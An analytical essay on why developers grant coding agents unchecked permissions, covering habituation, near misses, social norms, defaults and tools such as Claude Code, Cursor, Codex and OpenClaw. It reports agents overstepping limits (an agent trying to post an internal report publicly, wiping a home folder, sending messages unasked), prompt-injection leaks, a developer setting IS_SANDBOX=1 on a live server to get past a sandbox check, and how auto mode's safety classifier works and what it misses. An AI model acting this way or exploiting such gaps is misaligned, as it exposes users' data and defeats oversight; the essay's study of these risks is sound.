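An experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, provides some support from outside Anthropic. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority happened with a person's explicit approval. The experiment shares the main weakness of Anthropic's study, which is that it was a simulation. The 13.6 percent figure probably doesn't carry over to developers at work, but the conclusion that people shown an approval prompt often fail to stop a dangerous action seems sound.

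### What a clean record proves

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare events. A developer who reads every prompt can still lose caution after an agent completes hundreds of tasks without damage, because worrying less then seems sensible.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment that gave students pairs of gambles. In one pair, the students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2 points. Half of the students read the odds, and 64 percent of them chose the certain loss. The other half saw no odds and learned what each option did by pressing a button and watching the outcomes, as often as they liked. Only 28 percent of that group chose the certain loss.

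One reason is that people stop sampling too early. The students typically tried each option about seven times, and someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss. They also gave more weight to their latest draws, so even a loss they had seen could count for less after a few good outcomes. Both problems apply to developers, who have the added difficulty of learning about an agent by using it on real work. The students could sample without consequences before making a choice that counted.

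Suppose that one session in 1,000 causes serious damage, and that each session carries the same risk regardless of the others. A developer then has about a 47 percent chance (0.999^750) of getting through 750 sessions without damage. If 1,000 developers each ran 750 sessions, about 750 of their 750,000 sessions would be expected to cause damage. Roughly 470 developers would have had no damaging sessions, 355 would have had one, and 175 would have had two or more.

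The rate of one in 1,000 is only for illustration. The same calculation for other rates shows how much, or how little, a clean record can tell a developer:

| True rate of serious damage | Chance of 750 clean sessions | Damaging sessions expected among 1,000 developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93% | 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 750 |
| 1 in 500 | 22% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 250 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 7,500 |

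If an agent did damage in one session in 100, the chance of 750 clean sessions in a row would be less than one in 1,000, so a developer with that record can safely dismiss a rate that high. If it did damage in one session in 1,000, the chance would be about 47 percent. Statisticians usually set the cutoff at the rate where a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. If *p* is the rate of damage per session, then (1 − *p*)^750 = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 0.004. The 750 clean sessions therefore rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 0.4 percent, or one session in 250. Dividing 3 by the number of clean sessions gives a quick estimate of this limit.

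Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 in the same way takes about 3,000 clean sessions, or more than a year and a half at five sessions a day. By then the tool maker would probably have replaced the underlying model several times, and the developer could learn little about the current agent from the earliest sessions. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is reasonable for an agent's own mistakes but not for prompt injection, since attackers can appear at any time.

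It is still rational to learn from a clean record. A developer who at first feared damage in one of every ten sessions should relax after 750 good ones. The mistake is to treat uncommon damage as impossible, because a loss that would destroy a year's work matters even at a one-in-1,000 chance.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026), a software engineer with 25 years of experience, reports having stopped reviewing every line that coding agents wrote, even for software that other people would use, because the agents kept getting routine jobs right. Willison felt guilty about this and compared it to relying on another team's work without reading their code, although an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. The essay describes the habit as having an element of normalization of deviance, since each unchecked success makes Willison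 more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

This is one person's experience, and it concerns reviewing code, not approving actions. It still suggests that knowing about the drift does not stop it, because Willison had written about Rehberger's warning only five months earlier.

For many developers, though, learned confidence can't be the main explanation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 coding agent users, and 64 percent were still very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions. Habituation fits these respondents better, because it can lead people to take fewer precautions against a risk without making them less concerned about it.

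### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses often make people less careful, even though they reveal a danger and should make people more careful.

In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had taken risky shortcuts on a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might wreck it. Everyone had the same information about the chance of failure, but those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. The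 earlier escapes seem to have made the same odds feel less threatening.

Each safe return helped persuade NASA's engineers that the shuttle's O-rings could take the damage. A developer might reason the same way after an agent deletes a folder that happens to have a recent backup. They could easily conclude, correctly, that the backups work and overlook that the agent shouldn't have deleted the folder.

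Even a safeguard that works can produce this ambiguity. Anthropic describes an incident at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Anthropic rightly presents this as a success for auto mode, but it is also evidence that an agent may expose an internal document when its first plan fails. A developer who notices only the success will feel safer after the incident than before.

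Near misses could help developers judge risk when a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in one session in 100, and luck prevents the damage nine times out of ten. Serious damage then occurs in one session in 1,000, as before, and a developer still has a 47 percent chance of seeing none in 750 sessions, but should expect about seven near misses. A developer who counted them would have a fair idea of the danger before any damage occurred.

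That only works if the developer notices the escapes. In bypass mode, an agent can try something destructive, fail, and carry on with the task while nobody is watching. Habituation and near misses may therefore reinforce each other, because a developer who no longer reads what the agent does will also miss the evidence that might have restored some caution. This last step is an inference, since Dillon and Tinsley studied imagined space missions, where participants couldn't overlook the near miss because it was part of the story.

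### Changing or leaving?

If these mechanisms are at work, developers should hand over more control as they gain experience, and usage data show this pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with the user approving nothing by hand, compared with over 40 percent among users who had reached 750 sessions.

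Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as users steadily gaining trust. It also mentions a simpler explanation. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so even people who wanted full auto-approval from the start had to find the setting. Part of the rise may come from people learning how to turn it on, without becoming any less cautious.

The curve could also rise without any developer changing their behavior, if those who approve by hand are more likely to quit. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 approve everything automatically and 80 approve by hand. If all 20 auto-approvers but only 30 of the others reach 750 sessions, then 20 of the remaining 50 users, or 40 percent, are on auto-approval. Departures alone would explain the whole rise only if auto-approvers were about 2.7 times as likely as the others to get that far.

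That difference is large but not absurd, given how few people could have qualified. Users who signed up after 19 September had at most five months to reach 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. Such users are far from typical, and someone who doesn't stop to approve each action can get through more sessions. Many cautious users may still have been using Claude Code in February, only more slowly, so it may be too strong to say they left.

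The work and the agents may have changed as well. Experienced users probably take on bigger tasks, where approving each step becomes impractical. When outside developers used Anthropic's models through their own software, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Some of the extra trust may also have been deserved, because users who reached 750 sessions did so late in the period, when they may have had better models than many of the newcomers in the data. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

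Experienced users still did some supervising. They interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring, in which users let the agent work and step in when necessary. Some increase was likely anyway, because a user who approves each action has less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed at 17 percent by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. These interruptions are mostly about getting the job done properly, and they don't show whether the user would notice a dangerous command in time.

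At least part of the rise in auto-approval is probably a real change in individuals. Vance and colleagues followed the same students for three weeks and watched them become less careful, and a third of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said the same had happened to them. But the doubling from 20 to 40 percent probably overstates how much a typical developer changes, because the people at the far end of the curve were unusually busy.

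## How does a risky habit spread among people who share no employer?

Thousands of developers could each become less cautious for their own reasons. Approving an agent's work without reading it would then be common without being a norm. Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" would fit only loosely, because the engineers she studied worked out together what damage was acceptable. The term fits well only if one developer's habit changes what other developers consider acceptable.

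Most of the evidence for normalization of deviance comes from workplaces. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which found consistent signs of it in all five industries. People in those industries have managers, colleagues and procedures, but many developers who use coding agents have none of these, at least for their own projects.

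### What takes the place of NASA?

Vaughan's account relies on four features of NASA. Three have a rough counterpart among scattered developers.

| At NASA | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A work group that judged the O-rings flight after flight | Forums, blogs, talks and public configuration files | Developers see only what others choose to publish |
| Pressure from the budget and the launch schedule | Pressure to keep up with developers who seem faster | Nobody sets the deadline |
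| Information held in separate units | Harm that its victims never report | NASA recorded the damage, but many developers tell nobody |
| Formal sign-off before each launch | None | Nobody has to state that the risk is acceptable |

Developers who share no employer can pick up risky habits from each other's public talks and writing. In June 2025 Willison watched a talk by the programmer Armin Ronacher, who ran Claude Code in bypass mode and credited it with a huge gain in productivity. In *Agentic Coding*, Willison (2025) admitted "I haven't been brave enough to do this yet" and planned to try it inside a container. By October he was giving a talk about three projects finished in bypass mode within 48 hours. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison says that "so many people, myself included" run coding agents practically as root, meaning with unlimited rights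 over the computer. He might have adopted the habit without Ronacher, but his plan to try it followed directly from watching Ronacher's talk.

Developers also share the exact commands. In *The Power of Letting Go*, a developer describes a shortcut named "yolo" that starts Claude Code in bypass mode, thanks someone called Pete for it, and gives readers the line to paste into their own setup. The developer recommends the practice while calling it reckless.

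Posts like this one also create pressure to keep up. Its author claims to have released more working software in two months than in the previous year. In *I ran Claude Code on the server in bypass mode*, a developer who always works alone reports shipping faster than ever. Readers can see how fast these developers work, but they can't see the risk. The command in the second post also sets the variable IS_SANDBOX to 1, although the developer was mostly working on a live server, so anyone who pastes the command copies a misleading label.

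It is unclear how strong this pressure is, and having an employer may make developers more careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8 percent of respondents said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. This may be because they have more to lose at work. Even so, employers seem to restrain these developers somewhat, whereas Vaughan found much of the pressure towards risk inside the organization.

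The third counterpart, unreported harm, is probably worse than what Vaughan found. At NASA, everyone who worked on the boosters knew about the damage. When an agent deletes a developer's files, often nobody else finds out. In a Hacker News discussion of the developer Peter Steinberger's essay *Claude Code Is My Computer*, one commenter mentioned that Claude had written and run a script that wiped their home folder. The commenter had been using bypass mode on purpose, had backups and did not much care. The incident came up only because someone else had posted the essay.

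Selective reporting could distort what developers read about agents. Of the 1,000 imaginary developers in the earlier calculation, about 470 had no serious damage after 750 sessions each, and 530 had some. If one in ten of the first group writes about the experience but only one in fifty of the second does, readers will find 47 accounts without serious damage and about 11 with it. Roughly four in five accounts would be favorable, although most developers had suffered serious damage. The bias could also run the other way, since a spectacular loss is more interesting to write about than an ordinary week.

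Individual developers have no equivalent of formal sign-off, which makes them more like the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its partial meltdown in 1979. According to Barkett and colleagues, the operators handled routine anomalies informally instead of reporting them systematically, and their workarounds gradually became standard practice. Unlike individual developers, the operators shared a control room and an employer. But Barkett and colleagues also argue that where a technology has no mature standard, common practice becomes the baseline. That could happen without any organization.

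### What developers believe about each other

If common practice becomes the baseline, what developers believe about common practice matters. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms, which are what people believe others in their group do, from injunctive norms, which are what people believe others in their group approve of. The two can differ, as when a driver knows that most people speed but still expects disapproval for speeding.

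In pluralistic ignorance, people privately doubt a practice but think others accept it, so they keep quiet, and others take their silence as acceptance. *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993) found that Princeton students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student to be. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards this mistaken norm, but the women's did not.

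Developers could be in a similar position. Most respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues worried about excessive permissions, and a similar share regularly approved some actions without close review. This would fit people who go along with a practice they doubt because everyone else seems relaxed about it, and it would fit worried but busy people equally well. The survey did not ask respondents what they thought other developers did or felt, and a few questions about that would help distinguish the two explanations.

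Some developers describe almost the opposite of pluralistic ignorance. The blog post *Today's Bite Point* says that running an agent without checking each step was "slightly heretical" the previous spring, and that many people who used bypass mode "didn't widely admit to it". On this account, they used it privately and expected others to disapprove. If so, the habit may appear to have spread partly because people became more open about what they already did. Their openness could still encourage others by showing them that the practice was more common than they had thought.

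The remark is weak evidence because it is one person's recollection of an unknown circle of acquaintances, and nobody can easily count the people who kept quiet. Developers' impressions of each other vary widely. On programmers' forums, one developer insists that everyone who uses these tools seriously runs them in bypass mode, while another, who has used it for a year, assumes that only a very small minority does. Both are probably wrong, since Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

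*Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) gives a more direct glimpse of an injunctive norm. It recounts the October talk, given at an unofficial meetup for Claude Code enthusiasts in San Francisco. The audience cheered a slide saying that people should always use bypass mode, but not the next slide, which said that they should never use it. This audience was not typical, and the pair of slides was partly a joke, since Willison ended by advising people to live dangerously inside a sandbox. Still, anyone in the room with doubts would have heard plenty of approval and no dissent, which is how pluralistic ignorance persists.

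Others have tried to establish the opposite norm. The essay *dangerously skip permissions* calls unrestricted use "a bad standard to have". It accepts that no catastrophic accident has happened yet, but predicts that models will become more dangerous as they improve, so a developer who keeps the same habits takes on more risk every few months. *Today's Bite Point* argues instead that better models have made the old worries about single actions outdated. Because the two disagree about the risk itself, developers might not converge on one norm even if they knew exactly what everyone else did.

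### Thresholds

Knowing what developers think of a practice may not be enough to predict whether it spreads. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be taking part before that person joins in.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, then the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

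If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would be willing to join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer would probably conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second was peaceful apart from one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both crowds.

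Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower, and let *r*ₜ be the number taking part at step *t*. Then *r*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*r*ₜ), and the spread stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first crowd, *F*(*r*) is always one more than *r* until everyone has joined. In the second, *F*(1) = 1, so the spread stops at one person.

The result does not require evenly spaced thresholds. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is 12, about 4 people join, but if it is 13, practically everyone does.

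For coding agents, the model offers one explanation of how bypass mode could go from rare to common without a large change in anyone's attitude. Ronacher and other early users seem to have had low thresholds. Willison's remark about not being brave enough yet suggests a slightly higher one. Widespread use doesn't show that most developers approve, since some may have started using it only because many others already had.

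The model assumes that everyone can see how many people are taking part, but developers mostly see those who write about it, so ten enthusiastic posts could influence them more than a thousand quiet users. It also omits changes in thresholds, which may fall when a better AI model comes out or rise after an accident. No study seems to have measured these thresholds among users of coding agents.

### Do people copy each other's security habits?

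Two studies of Facebook users suggest that friends influence people's security choices, within limits. Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*, showed 50,000 users one of eight announcements about optional security features, such as an alert when someone logs in from a new device. Seven versions mentioned friends who used the features and one did not. The most effective version gave only the number of those friends, and it led 37 percent more viewers to look at the features than the non-social version did. But among the people who looked, those who had read about their friends were no more likely to switch a feature on.

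In that experiment, other people's example attracted attention without making the feature more persuasive. Something similar may happen with bypass mode. Readers can learn from a post that the setting exists and what to type without changing their view of the risk.

In *The Role of Social Influence in Security Feature Adoption* (2015), the same researchers followed how three of these features spread among 1.5 million Facebook users. People with many friends who used a feature were more likely to adopt it, especially if those friends came from separate social circles. But when only a small share of their friends used it, people with more such friends were less likely to adopt it, perhaps because the first people to adopt a security feature seem paranoid to their friends. The pattern reversed at a smaller share for the more noticeable features.

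This second study was not an experiment, and friends resemble each other in many ways, so some of the pattern may not be due to influence. But if visibility matters, bypass mode should spread poorly on its own, because nobody can see another developer's settings. It would then spread mainly through blog posts, talks and shared commands. Both Facebook studies also concern precautions, which take a little time, and a shortcut that saves time might spread more easily.

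Developers copy insecure code from strangers, so the same flaws can spread without a shared employer or manager. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow. They found some in 15.4 percent of the apps, and 97.9 percent of those, or about 196,000 apps, contained at least one insecure snippet.

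Copying flawed code is still different from accepting a risk. Most of these developers probably wanted working code and did not notice that it was insecure. Someone who copies the "yolo" shortcut can hardly miss the danger, because the full command contains the word "dangerously".

Skills, the reusable instruction packages for agents, are closer to the code that Fischer and colleagues studied, since a developer can adopt one without examining what it allows. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) matched 3,709 skills in GitHub projects to originals in a public registry. About 70 percent were nearly word-for-word copies, and developers never modified 53 percent after adopting them. When developers made changes, they rarely touched the rules for how the agent should behave. If the original approves tools in advance, the copy usually will too. Kapner and colleagues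 point out, however, that such an approval in Claude Code lasts only until the user's next message. It is therefore much weaker than a personal allow rule.

*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) maps copying in the most detail, reconstructing about 2.2 million adoptions of skills from the dated history of files on GitHub. A few repositories supplied almost all the copies. Developers mostly copied whole catalogs rather than single skills, so some probably adopted risky skills without choosing them. Only 20.9 percent of copies picked up a later change to the original, so a correction at the source seldom reaches the people who copied the mistake.

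But risky skills spread less than chance would predict. Seddik flagged skills that contained executable programs, approved tools in advance or told the agent to do something risky. These reached 28.6 percent of repositories, compared with an expected 41.1 percent. Developers may have avoided them, or they may have been too specialized to interest many people. This counts against the idea that risky set-ups spread because they are risky, but it is weak evidence about bypass mode, which a developer can turn on without copying any file.

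A study of engineers at one company suggests what developers who share no employer might be missing. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in the first four months of 2026. It compared those whose colleagues had recently used GitHub's command-line agent with those whose colleagues had not.

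| Colleagues who had used the agent | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's direct manager | +82% | +22% |

Among engineers who reviewed each other's code, the corresponding increase in the odds of a first try was only 54 percent. People in the same part of a company share goals, training and instructions from managers, which could make them adopt a tool at the same time without influencing each other. The researchers adjusted for the week and the division, but that cannot account for every such similarity. They also studied who tried an approved tool, not who turned off its prompts. Even so, colleagues' use was more strongly associated with trying the agent than with continuing to use it. This resembles the Facebook result that other people's example mainly gets someone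 to take a look.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, connects to messaging apps and can read files, run commands and send emails. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, was an early public advocate of bypass mode. *Claude Code Experience* (2025), a collection of developers' accounts, quotes him describing two months of using it on an ordinary Mac with "zero incidents". He knew that Anthropic intended the mode for containers without internet access, and he kept hourly backups.

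OpenClaw became popular very quickly. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that by 29 January 2026, the project had collected over 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, and people had copied its code more than 11,500 times. Willison reported that it had over 114,000 stars at two months old, even though it was hard to set up. Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* shows that it reached 100,000 stars in a fraction of the time that the three most-starred projects on GitHub took.

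A star is only a bookmark, and many people who gave one probably never installed the program. Censys, a company that scans the internet, provides better evidence of use. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* quotes its count of more than 21,000 installations that were reachable from the public internet on 31 January. Attackers could not necessarily get into these installations, but few users would have had a good reason to expose a personal agent to strangers.

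As the habit spread, researchers at Cisco warned of reports that OpenClaw had leaked passwords and access keys, which attackers could steal through prompt injection. Bitsight thought many users neither considered nor fully understood the risks. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Bitsight sell security products and so have an interest in such warnings, but the exposed installations were real.

OpenClaw spread too quickly to be a good example of normalization of deviance as Vaughan described it. NASA's engineers had years of safe returns to reassure them, but someone who installed OpenClaw in its first week of fame had no track record with it. Imitation and excitement explain that first wave better. Some users may also have carried over confidence from coding agents, as Steinberger perhaps did.

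Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Only 162, or about 0.6 percent, described a concrete security concern. The researchers used two language models to filter the posts and then read those that remained, so they may have missed some. They found no mistakes in a sample of 200 rejected posts, but a sample that size could still leave about 350 relevant posts undetected. The true share could therefore be as high as 2 percent, which is still small.

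A small share need not mean indifference, since people mostly use such forums to get help or show what they have built. Some users did report harm, at least when they were annoyed enough, and their complaints were sometimes serious. One user reported that the agent had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, and another that it had got stuck overnight and used about 2 million tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text.

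Other users often gave sensible advice in the comments. The researchers found 543 protective suggestions under the 162 posts. About 27 percent recommended limiting the agent's access, 17 percent recommended isolating it, and 10 percent recommended having a person approve its actions. One commenter wrote "Never run this on bare metal", meaning directly on a computer without isolation. People who discussed security evidently had an injunctive norm in favor of caution, although they may already have been the most careful users. The study does not show how many others read or followed the advice.

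### Has anyone traced the spread?

No study yet traces permission habits from one developer to another, and this is the main objection to a social explanation. Willison's account and the "yolo" shortcut are individual cases. The larger studies trace skills, code, precautions or the first use of a tool, and each differs from bypass mode in some way that could affect how it spreads.

Developers can also form similar habits without any contact with each other. Those who use the same agent see the same repetitive prompts, and many would get tired of them even if they never read about how others work. Better models reach everyone at about the same time and give everyone the same reason to relax. When many developers become less careful at once, they may be reacting to these shared conditions rather than copying each other.

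A study could separate these explanations. Some developers publish even their personal agent settings on GitHub, as Robbes and colleagues point out. Researchers could date each broad allow rule in those files, as Seddik did with skills, and check whether developers add one soon after someone they follow does. They would need to look for unusual wording, because thousands of people could independently write a rule that allows Python. The method would miss private files and anyone who turns on bypass mode when starting a session. An employer with records like Microsoft's could do better, but only for its own staff.

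For now, it seems likely that developers learn about bypass mode from each other. It is also plausible that they learn from each other to regard it as acceptable, but the evidence for this is much weaker, and a good part of the similarity in their habits could come from the shared design of the tools.

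## How far do tool makers' defaults set the norm?

Developers who work for different employers, or for themselves, often use the same tool, and the company that makes it chooses their initial settings. A default could set a norm because many people never change it, so it can determine what most of them do. It could also influence what they think they ought to do, because they may take it as the maker's view of what is reasonable. Claude Code is a useful case because Anthropic changed the default in 2026 from Manual mode to auto mode, in which a second AI model approves actions instead of the user.

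### How strong are defaults?

Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson combined the results of 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. Columbia Business School reports that making an option the default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. If two options were equally attractive, a shift of 0.68 would mean that about 63 percent of people choose an option when it is the default and about 37 percent choose it when the other option is the default. The results varied a lot. Most studies found the expected effect, but several found no significant effect and two found the opposite. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or the status quo.

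The average may be too high, because journals tend to publish positive results. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a similar dispute about nudges, a category that includes defaults. An influential analysis put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations, but according to later re-analyses, little of that remains after correcting for publication bias. Nudges also seem to work mainly on people who already wanted the option being promoted. If that holds for coding agents, developers should be more likely to keep a default that spares them interruptions than one that adds them.

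Permission settings also differ from a choice that people make once and forget, because a developer who keeps a default of asking for approval has to respond every time the agent asks.

### The default that many people left

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced auto mode's preview in March 2026, calls the original settings "purposefully conservative". Claude Code started in Manual mode, and Anthropic put several obstacles in front of bypass mode. The option that turns it on is called "--dangerously-skip-permissions". According to Claude Code Docs, users must first accept responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked, and they can't switch to bypass mode in a session they started without enabling it. On Mac and Linux computers, Claude Code also won't start in bypass mode with unlimited rights over the machine unless it detects a sandbox. That is probably why the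 solo developer who ran it on a live server set a variable labelling the server a sandbox.

Despite these obstacles, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode by the summer of 2026. One reason may be that the warning appears only once. Claude Code saves the user's acceptance, so a decision made in a few seconds covers every later session.

The old default may still have held some people back. Nobody knows how many sessions would have run unchecked if bypass mode had been the default, and the figure could easily have been much higher than a quarter. But the many developers who left Manual mode could hardly have thought that Anthropic recommended doing so, because the default showed them what the standard was.

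### From preview to default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal way of starting Claude Code in less than eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | Preview on the Team plan, which users had to turn on |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on most individual and team plans |
| Last week of October | Planned start as the default in most other Claude apps on those plans |
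| By 12 November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

The last date is when the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) checked the settings. It lists a few exceptions that still start in Manual mode, such as non-interactive runs and the set-up for organizations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for large companies and cloud platform customers to give their administrators time to review the change.

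If people had already chosen a starting mode other than auto, Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch to auto mode and keeps their setting if they decline. People who had never chosen a starting mode see a single notice and start in auto mode.

Smaller design choices steer developers toward auto mode too. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command now usually includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a developer can get rid of the prompts just when they are most annoying. After Claude Code proposes a plan, the first option for approving it also turns on auto mode. When Anthropic announced the new default, it stopped charging individual and team users for the extra computation that auto mode needs.

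Anthropic's advice also changed. In March the company recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, but by September its documentation described isolation as an optional additional defense. Some of auto mode's own rules also loosened. In March it blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, because that bypasses review by other people, but later versions generally allow it.

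Other rules became stricter over the same months, so the rules as a whole have not simply become more permissive. Auto mode now also blocks an agent from disabling security tests, merging a change that no human has approved, or starting another agent without approvals or a sandbox.

### What other tool makers chose

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made a similar change eleven weeks before Anthropic. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering new users a mode called "Ask Every Time" on 22 May 2026 and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later. Auto-review runs known-safe actions immediately, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and has a second model judge the rest. New users can still approve every action by hand, but only if they know to choose a list of pre-approved actions and leave it empty.

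Some existing users switched to Auto-review without meaning to. *Run mode not respected*, a July 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, concerns a pre-checked box in the approval prompt. Anyone who clicked "Run" without unchecking it changed their general setting to Auto-review, even if they had deliberately chosen a different mode. Someone replying, apparently from Cursor's staff, conceded that this "isn't clear enough on consent". Developers who approve prompts without reading them were the most likely to miss the box, so approval fatigue could have led them to change the setting by accident.

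OpenAI still makes the user the default reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. According to *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally works in a sandbox with no network connection, where it can edit the project and run commands freely. It asks the user before going beyond the sandbox, though users can choose automatic review, in which a second model answers those requests. *权限*, the Chinese edition of a newer OpenAI guide to permissions, still recommends asking for approval as the starting point for most tasks. In the desktop app, users must enable automatic review in the settings before they can select it.

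| Tool | What runs unreviewed by default | Who decides on most other actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Reading files and editing those in the project | A second AI model |
| Cursor | Known-safe actions, and shell commands that can run in the sandbox | A second AI model |
| Codex | Edits and commands inside a sandbox with no network | The user |

OpenAI kept its default even though its researchers share Anthropic's low opinion of frequent prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that approval friction makes people less secure because frustrated users turn off the sandbox, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy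 of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

The sandbox makes it easier for OpenAI to keep a human reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a user under the default settings. With automatic review, 713 went ahead and only three led to a question for the user. Automatic review was optional, but by April 2026 it accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI. A mode that saves time can evidently become common without being the default, at least among the staff of the company that built it.

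Google's Gemini CLI also asks for the user's approval by default, judging by the June 2026 blog post *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*. Its "yolo" mode approves everything, and the sandbox is a separate option, so users can remove the prompts without adding isolation.

GitHub has kept a person in charge at a later stage, when code is reviewed. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can approve pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's shared code. These approvals count towards the number a project requires only if an administrator turns this on. Copilot still gives its opinion on every pull request it reviews. A developer could follow that opinion without looking at the code, much as others approve permission prompts unread, and no setting would show it.

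Developers who build products on top of an agent can also replace its default. According to the *Runtime modes* documentation for T3 Code, an app that runs Codex, sessions started with full access and no approvals as of April 2026. OpenAI labels that combination "not recommended". Docker also runs Cursor's agent without prompts by default, but in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer, which T3 Code's default does not do.

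### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without further review, since developers can inspect those edits afterwards. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier checks how dangerous an action is and whether the user authorized it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop it from deleting branches in the shared repository, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

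The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision and an attacker's hidden instructions can't reach it directly. The drawback is missing context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or made it up.

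A separate check scans incoming material for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary permission prompts come back.

### Measured errors

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower review then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic's post from March 2026 gives the error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together:

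| Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked an ordinary action (10,000 from Anthropic staff's sessions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a real overreaching action (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
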